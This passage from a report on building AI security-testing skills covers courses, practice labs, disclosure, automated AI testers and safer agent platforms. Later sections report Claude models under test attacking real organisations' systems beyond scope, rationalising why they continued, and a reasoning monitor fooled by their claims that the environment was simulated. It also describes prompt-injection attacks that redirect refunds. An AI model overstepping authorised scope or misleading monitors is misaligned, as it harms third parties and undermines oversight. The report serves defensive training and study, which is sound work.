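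### A course of learning with seven products

Someone with a background in any of these fields can learn most of the work by fully testing one small system. Each stage below ends with something another person can inspect.

1. Build a small agent. It needs an imitation mailbox, an order lookup and a refund tool that records payments without making them. The learner should write the loop directly, without a ready-made agent framework, because that shows where outside text enters and where ordinary code could refuse a request. The product is a working program that handles 20 ordinary complaints and logs every tool call.
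2. Draw its threat model. The product is a one-page diagram of the agent, its tools and the people who can influence it, with a goal and a visible sign of success for each attacker. A friend should be able to read the log and decide, using only that page, whether an attack succeeded.
3. Map its permissions. The learner moves the agent to an empty cloud account and gives it an identity of its own. The product is a table that links the identity to its roles, each role to its permissions, and each permission to the data or actions it opens. A second column records which permissions the agent used on the 20 complaints. Any permission it never used needs a reason to stay.
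4. Test it in a private lab. The product is a record of every attempt, including the failures, with the version of the model and the settings. It should cover ordinary requests, direct calls to the tools, hostile emails and at least one attack through saved notes.
5. Repair it. The product is a change to the code or permissions, with one sentence naming the step of the attack that it blocks. A learner who can't write that sentence may have changed only the wording that the attack happened to use.
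6. Retest it. The product is a table of results before and after the repair, for attacks and ordinary work alike. If hostile payments fall from 9 in 60 to none, but correct refunds fall from 58 in 60 to 41, the repair has damaged the agent.
7. Write the report. It should fit on two or three pages, begin with what a stranger could do, and state what nobody tested. Another learner should then try to reproduce the main finding from the report alone.

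The drawback of this exercise is that the learner already knows where the flaws are. Two learners can fix that by secretly adding flaws to their own agents and swapping agents before the fourth stage. One of them might instead hand over an agent with no deliberate flaws, because real testers have to decide when to stop looking.

The order can change with the learner's background. A cloud identity engineer may finish the third stage in an evening but need several weeks for the fourth. Everyone should use invented data. They should also set a spending limit, because hundreds of attempts on a commercial model cost money and a faulty agent can loop all night.

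### Places to practise

Ready-made environments let learners look for flaws they didn't plant themselves. For agents, there is AgentDojo, a free collection of simulated tasks and attacks from researchers at ETH Zurich, which CAISI used for its hijacking tests. Its stock attacks are old, but learners can add new ones.

CloudGoat, from Rhino Security Labs, sets up deliberately vulnerable resources in a learner's own AWS account. Several of its exercises involve using one small permission to gain a larger one. A learner should run it in an account that contains nothing else and delete the resources afterwards. Cloud services change often, so it helps to check when an exercise was last updated before starting it. These two environments keep the agent and the cloud account separate, but the learner can join them by giving the home-made agent one of the vulnerable identities and then trying to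 reach the protected data by email.

The paid options are current. SpecterOps, an identity security company, has sessions of its AI course running until 31 December 2026. It also teaches separate courses on attacking Microsoft's Azure cloud and Entra ID, and on paths between identities, and runs large practice networks for organisations. Students of the SANS Institute's AI course keep a virtual machine (a simulated computer) containing 15 full labs, five shorter ones and a set-up exercise. They can repeat these at home, but not on recent Macs, because the virtual machine doesn't run on Apple's own processors.

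### Courses and certificates

The three main commercial offerings differ a good deal in depth. *SpecterOps & OpenAI launch AI security training course* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes an eight-hour course that covers building and assessing agents, attacking them, and using AI in other security work. Students get 30 days of access to the material and a separate 30 days of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Eight hours is enough to introduce these three subjects, and the course would suit managers who commission tests as well as testers.

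SANS Institute's *SEC536* takes three days with an instructor, or 18 hours of self-paced study. Students should be comfortable with web interfaces and basic application security, but don't need a background in AI, so the course fits the web tester best. Two of the 15 labs are specifically about attacking agents and MCP servers. Others cover memory poisoning, prompt injection and flaws in the surrounding software. Some, such as those on attacking computer vision, have little to do with a refund agent.

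OffSec's *Advanced AI Red Teaming (AI-300)* (2026) has eleven modules, covering topics including agents, multi-agent systems, tools, cloud AI platforms and threat modelling. The last module is a simulated attack on a company. Its syllabus is the closest match to the learning sequence above, although a syllabus doesn't show how well the course is taught.

None of the three outlines has a module on the identities and delegated permissions that agents use in the cloud, though OffSec's infrastructure module comes closest. Neither the SANS nor the OffSec outline lists the design of repeated trials as a topic, but SANS promises to teach the measured success rates of particular attacks. A web tester who took either course might become much better at attacking models but still need help with roles, tokens and the statistics of failed attempts.

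OffSec and GIAC offer certificates that require an exam. OffSec advertises the exam for its OSAI certificate as a 24-hour challenge. The SANS course prepares students for the AI Penetration Tester certificate from GIAC, its sister organisation, which promises practical tasks in a realistic lab. GIAC sells that certificate only in advance and together with a course until general sales begin on 9 February 2027, so an employer who requires it today will rule out nearly everyone. Under GIAC's published objectives, candidates must "understand" or "be familiar with" subjects, so how well a pass demonstrates skill will depend on the practical tasks.

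Exam length also limits which skills can be tested. GIAC's Offensive AI Analyst exam, a related qualification, has 56 questions in two hours, or just over two minutes for each. If the new exam has a similar format, it could check whether someone can carry out a known attack, but hardly whether they can spend a week on an unfamiliar agent and choose sensibly what to try next. Certificates can also remain valid after the knowledge they tested is out of date. According to GIAC's *GAIPS Beta FAQs*, people who passed the trial version of its AI platform security exam hold that certificate for four years, a long time in a field where a new model can overturn last year's results.

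| Route | What it mainly teaches | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour introduction | Vocabulary, common attacks, how agents fail | That someone has met the subject |
| Course with set labs | Known techniques, with guidance | That someone completed the exercises |
| Practical certificate | Working alone against the clock | Performance on the examiner's chosen systems |
| Competition | Persistence and adapting an attack | Success when the goal is known and a flaw may exist |
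| Bug bounty | Real products, and writing reports that companies accept | That someone found at least one flaw that mattered |
| Supervised work | Scope, clients, dead ends, repairs and retests | Performance on real systems, if the supervisor is candid |

Competitions and bounties reward successes, so they can produce people who are very good at finding one way in but have little practice at reporting what they looked for and did not find. A testing team needs both skills. A bounty report has an advantage over most certificates because a company with no interest in flattering the finder has agreed that the flaw was real. Supervised work covers the most competences, but it is the hardest to get and its results are often confidential.

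### Whether training carries over to real work

OffSec's *The AI Security Skills Gap* (2026) claims that practical labs build abilities that lectures and multiple-choice exams cannot. That is plausible, because security testing is a practical skill. But OffSec's main supporting figure is that 73% of cybersecurity professionals in ISC2's survey expect AI to create a need for more specialised skills, which is an opinion about future skills and doesn't compare ways of teaching them. SANS promises that participants will be able to assess AI systems "with confidence", but confidence doesn't guarantee that their assessments will be correct.

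The SANS and OffSec course descriptions don't compare students with similar people who did not take the course. Without that comparison, a company can't tell whether a course made its students better at testing or attracted people who were already good at it.

Only part of the improvement is likely to last. A student in a lab on memory poisoning knows that the memory is vulnerable, and SANS supplies video walkthroughs for all its labs. A tester at work has no such hints and must also get permission, cope with missing documents and persuade an engineer to fix something. Practice with the techniques should still save time once the tester suspects the right weakness.

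A training company could measure this at modest cost by randomly choosing which applicants take the course now and which take it later. Three months after the first group finishes, both groups would test the same unfamiliar agent, which would contain ten planted weaknesses. Suppose scores typically vary by about two weaknesses around the average (a standard deviation of two). With 16 people in each group, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of two weaknesses. It would need about 64 in each group to have the same chance of detecting an improvement of one.

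An employer can test applicants without waiting for such a study. The shop, for example, could give each applicant half a day with a small, flawed copy of its agent and ask for a one-page report. Half a day is short, and the shop would have to pay applicants for their time, but it would see how they work on the kind of system it uses.

### Permission and disclosure for people who are still learning

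Unlike a consultant with a client, a learner usually has nobody who can authorise an attack. Buying an account on an agent product does not include permission to attack it, and unauthorised access can be a crime under the UK's Computer Misuse Act and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A private lab avoids most of this risk, but the learner still rents the model and the cloud account from other companies, whose terms may forbid some kinds of test.

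A bug bounty permits testing only within its published rules. Some schemes cover the website but exclude anything the model can be persuaded to do, and a few may allow attacks on the model only if they target the tester's own data. The safest way to show that an agent leaks other customers' information is to open two accounts, where the rules allow it, and get the agent to leak data from one to the other. A tester who sees a stranger's data should stop, keep no more than the report requires and tell the company.

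Security researchers normally report flaws through coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the company privately, give it time to fix the flaw and then publish. Sinha and colleagues point out that this works less well for AI, because many well-known weaknesses of models have no known fix. Ordinary computing has a few such cases, including Spectre, a family of processor flaws with no general fix. Manufacturers block particular Spectre attacks and make the rest harder to carry out.

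They suggest treating the unfixable weakness as a class and each exploitable case as a separate flaw. For the refund agent, "the model sometimes obeys text in emails" describes the class, which no one at the shop can remove. "The refund tool pays into any account named in an email" is a flaw a programmer can fix this week. A report that starts with the specific flaw is more likely to result in a repair.

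Agents also make it harder to decide whom to tell about a flaw, because several companies may share responsibility for one agent. Sinha and colleagues expect disclosure to take longer and require more coordination. Some people who see AI flaws as a separate kind of problem want new disclosure centres for them. These could help with reports that ordinary security teams reject because no code is broken. But someone reporting a flaw often can't tell from outside whether the model or a tool is at fault, so separate centres would need a quick way to pass reports to each other.

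### The shortage of junior posts

Learning the work is easier than getting a first job in it. In ISC2's 2026 survey of security professionals who use AI at work, 56% said that AI had reduced the need for entry-level staff over the past year and 12% said that it had increased the need, according to the slides from NIST's July webinar. But 53% agreed that AI was creating new types of entry-level role. Both findings can be true if there are fewer new roles than roles lost. The survey recorded the impressions of people already in work and didn't count posts, but the slow growth in adverts with junior titles also suggests weaker demand for entry-level staff.

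Employers have an understandable reason to avoid beginners. A senior tester has to spend time supervising a junior one, who may then leave for a rival that paid nothing towards the training. If every company avoids beginners, they all compete for the same few experienced people. SANS recommends two general courses, on attackers' techniques and on penetration testing, before its AI course, so it also expects most students to start in conventional security work.

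A beginner can do some of the work that a real test of an agent requires, under supervision. They can keep the copy of the agent matched to the original, update the list of permissions, repeat old attacks after each model change and read a sample of replies for leaks. The senior tester would set the scope, choose the new attacks and check the findings. Each task also teaches part of the job. After reading 200 replies, a beginner will have seen refusals, crashes and near misses that courses don't cover.

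Some of the best candidates to become testers may already work for the shop. A support employee knows how honest customers ask for refunds and which excuses thieves use, and a cloud administrator knows why the overnight agent got its administrator role. Either could join an outside consultant's test and take over the routine retests afterwards. The shop would need to include this training in the consultant's contract, because a consultant paid only for a report has little reason to teach anyone.

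## Whether automated testing and safer defaults can reduce the need for specialists

Training a tester takes months, and a shop may not want to wait that long to switch on its overnight refund agent. It could have an AI system test the agent by attacking it in place of a person, which would add to the supply of testing skill. Or it could build the agent on a platform whose default settings prevent the worst mistakes, so that an ordinary developer needs to know less about security.

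### How an AI tester works

An AI tester is itself an AI agent, with tools such as scanners, a web browser and a command line. T Y and Nath (2026), in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, describe the simplest design as a loop in which one model observes the target, plans a step and acts. Other designs divide the work among several models. A careful design might test a copy of the refund agent like this:

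1. A planner model receives the scope of the test and a summary of what earlier steps found, such as that the refund tool accepts a bank account number.
2. The planner proposes a test, in this case a refund on an order that belongs to another invented customer.
3. An executor model turns the proposal into a tool call.
4. Ordinary code compares the call with the written scope, then runs it or rejects it.
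5. A validator repeats the attack and looks for the agreed sign of success, a payment in the imitation payment service's records.
6. The program stores the evidence and gives the planner a short summary, and the loop starts again.

Some systems leave out the validator or the scope check. Others, including the early system PentestGPT, have a person approve each action.

The summary in step 6 matters because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe a test in which their own system wrote a report that contradicted its evidence and described files it had never opened. By then, the early evidence had dropped out of the model's input. In their worked example, the model can take in 200,000 word fragments, its instructions use 12,000 and each phase of the test adds 28,000. The limit is therefore

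(200,000 − 12,000) / 28,000 ≈ 6.7 phases

A summary of 1,500 fragments per phase raises the limit to about 125 phases. However, the summary may omit a detail that matters later, such as the bank account input.

An AI tester also adapts to what it finds, which makes its work harder to repeat. Noumi and colleagues measure this with

α = I(P; O) / H(P)

Here H(P) measures how unpredictable the tester's sequence of actions is, and I(P; O) measures how much of that uncertainty disappears once we know what the tester observed. A scanner that always runs the same checks scores 0, and a tester whose observations fully determine its steps scores 1. After a repair, the shop should replay the recorded attacks, because a fresh run that finds nothing may not have tried them.

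### The Zero Energy result

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this network had no planted way in, unlike an easier one that a model first beat in April. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the harder network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

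| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If the 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra were independent, they are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78% on this network, but they can't be used to establish a rate for other networks.

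AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit help with hacking, so the results don't describe the public versions. The network had automated defences, but no security staff monitored it. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most corporate ones and contained no cloud systems or real users. These conditions make the result weaker evidence about attacks on real companies. They matter less for an authorised test, where the client may give the tester a head start and tell the security staff not to intervene.

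### From attacking networks to testing agents

Some of the models' skill should carry over. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, as a tester must when working out what a hijacked refund agent could reach. But a model could complete the network exercise by finding one route, while the shop needs to know about as many routes as possible, which of them matter and what the tester did not try. The exercise also didn't test whether the models could get another model to misuse its permissions.

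*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an earlier AISI exercise that comes closer to testing an AI cloud identity system. Staff spent two weeks using several models to attack a copy of the institute's own research platform, which runs on AWS. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One model found a five-step chain that let it raise its privileges and read data it had no permission to see. This took less than £150 of model time, and the whole project cost less than £1,000.

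AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed this chain. Since AISI employs security specialists, their view is fairly strong evidence that a model can find permission paths that competent people overlook. But no human testers had the same two weeks for comparison, and the target was a research platform rather than an agent.

There is also direct evidence that AI systems can attack agents through the text those agents read. Kurakin and colleagues and Gray Swan each used automated attackers, which found wordings that hijacked recent models, often after many attempts. The scenarios were simulated, though, and the attackers knew what they had to make the agent do. No AI tester in these studies examined an assembled agent, traced a hostile email through to the agent's cloud permissions and reported everything wrong with the agent. AI testers have therefore done the main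 parts of the job only separately, but it would be rash to assume that they can't combine them.

A buyer could measure an AI tester's recall and precision by running it on a copy of an agent that contains a known number of planted weaknesses. Suppose there are 20, and the tester reports 30 problems, of which 12 are among the 20 and the rest are false. Its recall, the share of real weaknesses it found, is 12/20, or 60%. Its precision, the share of its reports that are right, is 12/30, or 40%. Buyers need both figures to judge the tester, so a supplier who advertises only one is giving an incomplete result.

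Noumi and colleagues point out that recall also has a maximum, which depends on what the tester tries. If five of the 20 weaknesses involve how the model responds to hostile text, a product that checks only code and web pages can find at most 75% of them, however good its scanner is.

### False findings and missing context

AISI also pointed a coding agent at its platform's source code and asked for a security review. This was the easiest method to start and produced the most findings labelled "high" or "critical". An experienced engineer then found that many were less serious than labelled or impossible to exploit. Some were compromises the engineers had made on purpose, and others were problems that another part of the code already prevented. Sorting the findings took so long that this method used the most human time.

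The price of an AI test can mislead a buyer because it leaves out the work of checking the results. Suppose a test costs £150 and reports 40 problems, and an engineer who costs £60 an hour needs 45 minutes to check each one. The checking costs £1,800, 12 times as much as the test. The checking also needs someone who knows the system well, and a small company may have only one such person.

A second model can do some of the checking. Suppose 10 of 1,000 hostile emails work, and a validator recognises 90% of successes but wrongly flags 5% of failures. It reports 9 real successes and about 50 false ones, so only 15% of its reports are right. Adding a second validator with the same error rates would raise this to about 77% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but would leave it at 15% if the two always made the same mistakes. Noumi and colleagues call a two-stage check the only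 economical remedy for unreliable scoring.

Noumi and colleagues also warn against recording an attack as failed when the validator could not judge it. If 5 of 100 attacks succeed, 85 fail and the validator can't interpret the replies to the other 10, the success rate is between 5% and 15%. Reporting 5% would treat the 10 unclear cases as safe, but the researchers argue that these tend to be the most evasive and severe.

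Missing context can make an AI tester miss real problems as well as report false ones. The shop may let customers keep broken lamps worth less than £50 because return postage costs too much. An AI tester could report this as a way to get free lamps, when the manager has already accepted the loss. It could also see the agent refund an order to a new bank account and not report it, because the code was written to allow that. To know that the payment is wrong, the tester needs the shop's rules, and often nobody has written them down. A human tester can ask the finance team. An AI tester could too if the shop gave it a way to, but somebody at the shop would still have to answer.

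### Who sets the limits of the test

A human tester who reaches an unfamiliar server can stop and phone the client, but an AI tester may work through the night and take thousands of actions before anyone reviews them. Noumi and colleagues argue that writing limits on what it may test into its instructions cannot enforce them, since instructions do not filter what the system runs. The scope check in step 4 of the loop therefore has to be ordinary code.

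Content in the target system can also manipulate the AI tester through indirect prompt injection. If the shop's copied mailbox still contained a thief's old email, the instructions in that email could influence the tester, which has more dangerous tools than the refund agent. T Y and Nath warn that a manipulated tester could take real actions against unintended targets.

Tests have already reached unintended targets without an outside attacker. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models under test entered real organisations' systems, including the three it had disclosed in July. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target, but a misconfiguration had left the model connected to the internet, and the instructions did not state which systems were in scope. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world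 systems during testing* (2026), the cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

A competent supervisor could have checked the connection from inside the test environment before each exercise, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. In July it treated them mainly as operational failures, but it no longer does. It now finds that the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but treated it as in scope because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional one. Another model stopped when it concluded that the systems were real, but usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from points in the same record. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task, found no way to do so, and went on to attack outsiders.

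Reviewing the runs afterwards was also difficult. In its July review of 141,006 runs, Anthropic found that six, about one in 23,500, had reached real organisations. The review missed a group of runs that also had internet access, so the fourth incident went unnoticed until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no further case as serious. It also tested a newer monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. The monitor would have missed the most serious incident because it accepted the model's repeated statements that the environment was simulated. A supervisor who reads only an AI tester's own explanation could make the same mistake.

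Some tests cannot be isolated because they need the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after AISI had deliberately given it internet access. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during evaluations over the summer. Most of these tests measured hacking ability with safeguards off, so they are a poor guide to how often a commercial testing product would act outside its authorised scope.

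More capable models do not necessarily respect limits better. In September AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that later solved Zero Energy, took unsanctioned actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Anthropic, by contrast, found that newer models did better. In a simulated version of its worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is still far too often for a tester that works unattended. The shop may need less of a specialist's time if an AI system makes the attempts, but whoever sets up the test must be able to define its scope, enforce it in code and stop a run.

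### Platforms that ask less of developers

IBM's two penetration tests led Eykholt and colleagues to propose reducing what developers need to know about security. They argue that providers of ordinary cloud services spell out which security duties are theirs and which are the customer's, while AI developers often leave security to the model through vague instructions, or to users who can't judge the risk. Telling every developer to become an expert in prompt injection is unlikely to work. They want researchers to supply ready-made, hardened sandboxes that a developer can add to an agent with a simple call.

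Judging by the technical advice from Eykholt and colleagues, such a sandbox would run the agent's code under an account with very few privileges, and the operating system would restrict which files and system functions the code could use. Outgoing connections would reach only approved destinations, and this restriction alone would have made IBM's attacks on both products harder to carry out. The sandbox would start from a minimal copy of the system, without unnecessary tools or leftover passwords. They do not measure whether developers build safer agents when they have such a sandbox.

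A sandbox would not prevent a fraudulent refund, because the agent makes the payment through a tool it is supposed to use. One default that helps is for the platform to give each new agent an identity with no permissions and have the developer add them one at a time. The Google and AWS services that Unit 42 examined did nearly the opposite by giving agents access to other files or other agents' memories.

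The other is a design in which untrusted text can supply information but can't choose actions. At the shop, a customer would log in and complain through a form. A model with no tools would read the complaint and fill in an order number and one of five reasons. Ordinary code would check that the order belonged to the customer, look up the price and the card used for the purchase, and decide whether to refund, replace or pass the case to an employee. A hostile complaint could make the model choose the wrong reason but couldn't redirect the payment. Noumi and colleagues see defensive practice moving away from better-worded instructions and converging on this kind of separation.

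| Problem at the shop | Hardened sandbox | Narrow default permissions | Code that chooses the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spreadsheet makes the agent run an attacker's program | Confines the program | Limit what it can reach with the agent's token | Helps only if the agent no longer runs such programs |
| An email redirects a refund to a thief | No effect | Little effect, since refunds are the agent's job | Blocks it by using the original card |
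| The overnight role can read every record | No effect | Prevent it until someone widens the role | Limits which records a deceived model can request |
| A customer lies about a broken lamp | No effect | No effect | No effect |

This makes the agent less flexible. A complaint about a parcel that contained someone else's lamp, a broken vase and no receipt fits none of the five reasons, so an employee has to handle it. If many complaints are like that, the shop loses much of the benefit of using an agent.

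### Loosened defaults and complicated rules

Developers loosen restrictions that get in their way. The shop's engineer chose the administrator role because the narrower one kept producing errors. A safer platform would produce more such errors at first. Relying on developers to tighten loose defaults is no better. The agent-building platform in IBM's second test had few restrictions because its makers assumed customers would add safeguards before going live.

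Narrow default permissions can still help when many people override them. Suppose 1,000 companies build agents on a platform with broad default permissions, and 200 narrow them, leaving 800 exposed. If the defaults are narrow instead, and permission errors lead half of the companies to widen them too far, 500 are exposed. The platform can reduce this number by making it easier to grant one missing permission than a broad role. For example, when an overnight agent fails to read a delivery date, the error message could offer that single permission for a week, while the platform requires a second person to approve an administrator role.

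Complicated rules are a harder problem, and IBM's own advice calls for them. Eykholt and colleagues consider ordinary roles insufficient for agents and recommend access rules that depend on the user, the sensitivity of the data, the tool and the task. They also found OpenClaw's permission lists easy to misconfigure. OpenClaw lets users set policies at four levels. If each level can allow a tool, forbid it or leave it unset, there are 3⁴, or 81, combinations for every tool, and few users will know what all of them do.

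A platform can hide much of this complexity by offering a few tested profiles, such as "reads one mailbox" or "drafts payments for approval". Its specialists would then write and test the detailed rules once for thousands of customers. Fewer specialists would be needed, but they would have to be very good, because a flaw in a shared profile would expose every customer at once. Large providers do make such mistakes. Microsoft's 2025 token flaw, for example, affected almost every organisation on its identity service.

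No profile can include a rule that only the shop knows, such as its £50 limit for letting customers keep broken lamps. The shop's developer would have to add that rule to the refund code and write a few direct calls to check it, such as one requesting a refund for a £51 lamp without a return. The developer wouldn't need to be a penetration tester to write these calls, and the platform could repeat them automatically after every change.
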